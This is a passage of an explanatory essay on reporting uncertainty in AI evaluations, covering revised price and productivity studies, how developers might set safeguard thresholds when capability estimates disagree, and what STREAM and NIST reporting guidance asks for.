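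Zhu disclosed the reversal in September, in both the results and the limitations. He wrote that the data did not establish the direction of the per-task price, only that it had moved differently from the price per token. Even the evidence for that difference depended on how its uncertainty was calculated. The difference was about 1.0 a year under all three methods, but only one method gave an interval that excluded zero, and that interval started at just 0.02. Zhu had a good reason to prefer that method, because it accounts for the two price series sharing data.

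But the abstract omitted these qualifications, and Zhu wrote in his advice to statistical agencies that token and task prices had "moved in opposite directions". He withdrew the per-task result in November. Some of the estimates are positive and others negative, and every interval includes zero, so his data don't establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell.

Zhu's central result from September also weakened. Removing six suspect benchmarks had changed the yearly decline by 0.49, but in the November version the change is 0.17 under the treatment of error he had chosen in advance, with an interval that includes zero. The broader finding held up better, as following the prices of individual models misses about 87% of the estimated decline in the September version and 86% in the November one.

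### How a qualified result loses its qualification

The abstract of Zhu's September version left out qualifications from his results section. Other people's summaries can leave out even more, as happened with METR's second developer trial, which METR considers unreliable. In February 2026, METR reported time savings of 18% for the ten returning developers and 4% for the 47 new ones, but called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit from AI had grown.

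*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that posts then presented this as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. That summary leaves out the interval, the smaller result for most participants, and METR's warning about its own data. It also treats the time saved as a productivity gain of the same size, but taking 18% less time per task means completing about 22% more tasks per hour.

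Bowley corrected the claim but dropped some qualifications himself. He repeated the first trial's finding that developers were 19% slower, but left out the wide interval. He also wrote that developers are now so reliant on AI that they won't work without it, but METR thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

METR's own wording didn't help. Its post opens by describing the first result as a "20% slowdown" and gives the exact figure and interval only several paragraphs later. It also calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", which could be read as a slowdown. Clearer wording would build the uncertainty into the finding:

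> For ten returning developers, the effect of AI on task time was between a 38% cut and a 9% increase, and even this range is unreliable because developers withheld some tasks.

Anyone who quotes this sentence in full also quotes its qualifications. People can still shorten it, but it gives no single percentage they could quote as the result.

### Deciding on a threshold when estimates disagree

A changed conclusion matters most when a decision depends on it. Suppose again that a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system with a 50% horizon above 8 hours. Some of the 16 estimates for Opus 4.6 are above 8 hours and others are below, so the developer needs a policy for what to do when estimates disagree.

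One policy is to act on the least favourable reasonable result. For a dangerous capability, this is the highest estimate, so Opus 4.6 would get the safeguards. Under this policy, people don't have to agree on the best specification, and a developer can't avoid the safeguards by choosing a convenient headline estimate. Anthropic's slope ratios of 1.86 to 4.3 would have counted as crossing a threshold of 2.

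However, adding alternatives can only raise the highest estimate, never lower it. As with record-setting systems, the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. With independent errors of a factor of 1.5, the highest of 16 would be about twice the true value. Real specifications share data, so the exaggeration should be smaller, but testing more alternatives still makes a developer more likely to cross the threshold. The policy therefore gives developers a reason to test fewer alternatives, or to argue that the inconvenient ones are unreasonable.

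The other policy is to act on the best-supported estimate, with a safety margin that reflects the costs of being wrong. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed risk, and *p* the probability that the system is really above the threshold. Withholding safeguards has an expected cost of *pM*, and adding them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding them is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

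The table shows the resulting margin for the 8-hour threshold. The calculation assumes that the true horizon follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on the estimate, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 1.5.

| Cost of a missed risk | Add safeguards if *p* exceeds | Add safeguards if the estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 8.0 hours |
| 2 times as high | 33% | 6.7 hours |
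| 9 times as high | 10% | 4.8 hours |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 3.1 hours |

If a missed risk is nine times as bad as a false alarm, all 16 estimates for Opus 4.6 justify safeguards, so the choice of specification doesn't affect the decision. If it is only twice as bad, 11 of the 16 do, and the decision depends on the specification. METR's interval for this model implies more uncertainty than a factor of 1.5, which would make the margins larger.

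This policy uses the evidence better, but someone has to choose the best-supported estimate and put numbers on the costs. A developer who does both has an incentive to set the margin too low. Publishing the method and margin before testing the system would limit this risk, or an outside body could set them.

False alarms can delay useful products and lead to safeguards that block legitimate users, such as security staff who need help finding flaws in their own software. People also learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. A missed risk could give an attacker serious help, and the developer may be unable to undo the damage.

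The harm a missed risk can cause depends partly on the kind of release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that decisions to release a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it, are often irreversible. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can add safeguards later, though some harm may occur first. The case for using the least favourable result, or a very large margin, is therefore stronger before releasing the weights of a model that might cause severe harm. A moderate margin may be enough for a release that the developer can restrict later.

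Sometimes more testing can resolve the disagreement. For Opus 4.6, that would mean new private tasks resembling the public ones. A short delay to run them makes sense if it would do less harm than the mistake likely to be made without them.

### What the reporting guidance asks for

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is a checklist for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests or the risk judgments based on them. On uncertainty, the checklist asks for "uncertainty measures" and the number of runs. The item closest to sensitivity analysis asks whether the report provides "results from ablations/alternative testing conditions". (An ablation removes one part of a set-up to see what difference it makes.)

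That item concerns how evaluators run the test. No item in STREAM's summary checklist calls for reanalysing the same results with another difficulty measure, curve or scoring rule, so a report could satisfy the checklist with a single statistical specification.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two relevant documents in early 2026. It announced the first in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which recommends "explicitly adopting a model for analyzing evaluation results and disclosing related assumptions". NIST doesn't mention sensitivity analysis in the announcement, but it asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first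 but not on the second, according to NIST. The conclusion that one model is better can therefore change with the kind of accuracy being estimated, even when the scores stay the same.

The second document is a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The announcement does not set out a requirement for sensitivity analysis.

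The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies including those of the UK, the US and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). The document does not cover how to interpret results, but it tells evaluators who refine a test protocol over several rounds to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The same kind of record would suit changes to the statistical analysis.

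Developers who already follow STREAM can report a sensitivity analysis without a new format. They can report the grid of alternative estimates with the alternative testing conditions. STREAM also asks developers to state "falsification" conditions and whether they registered them in advance, and they can include the threshold and the results that would change the verdict there. If equally good analyses lead to different conclusions, the developer can report that under the item on notable disagreements over interpretation. If some details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer give them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.
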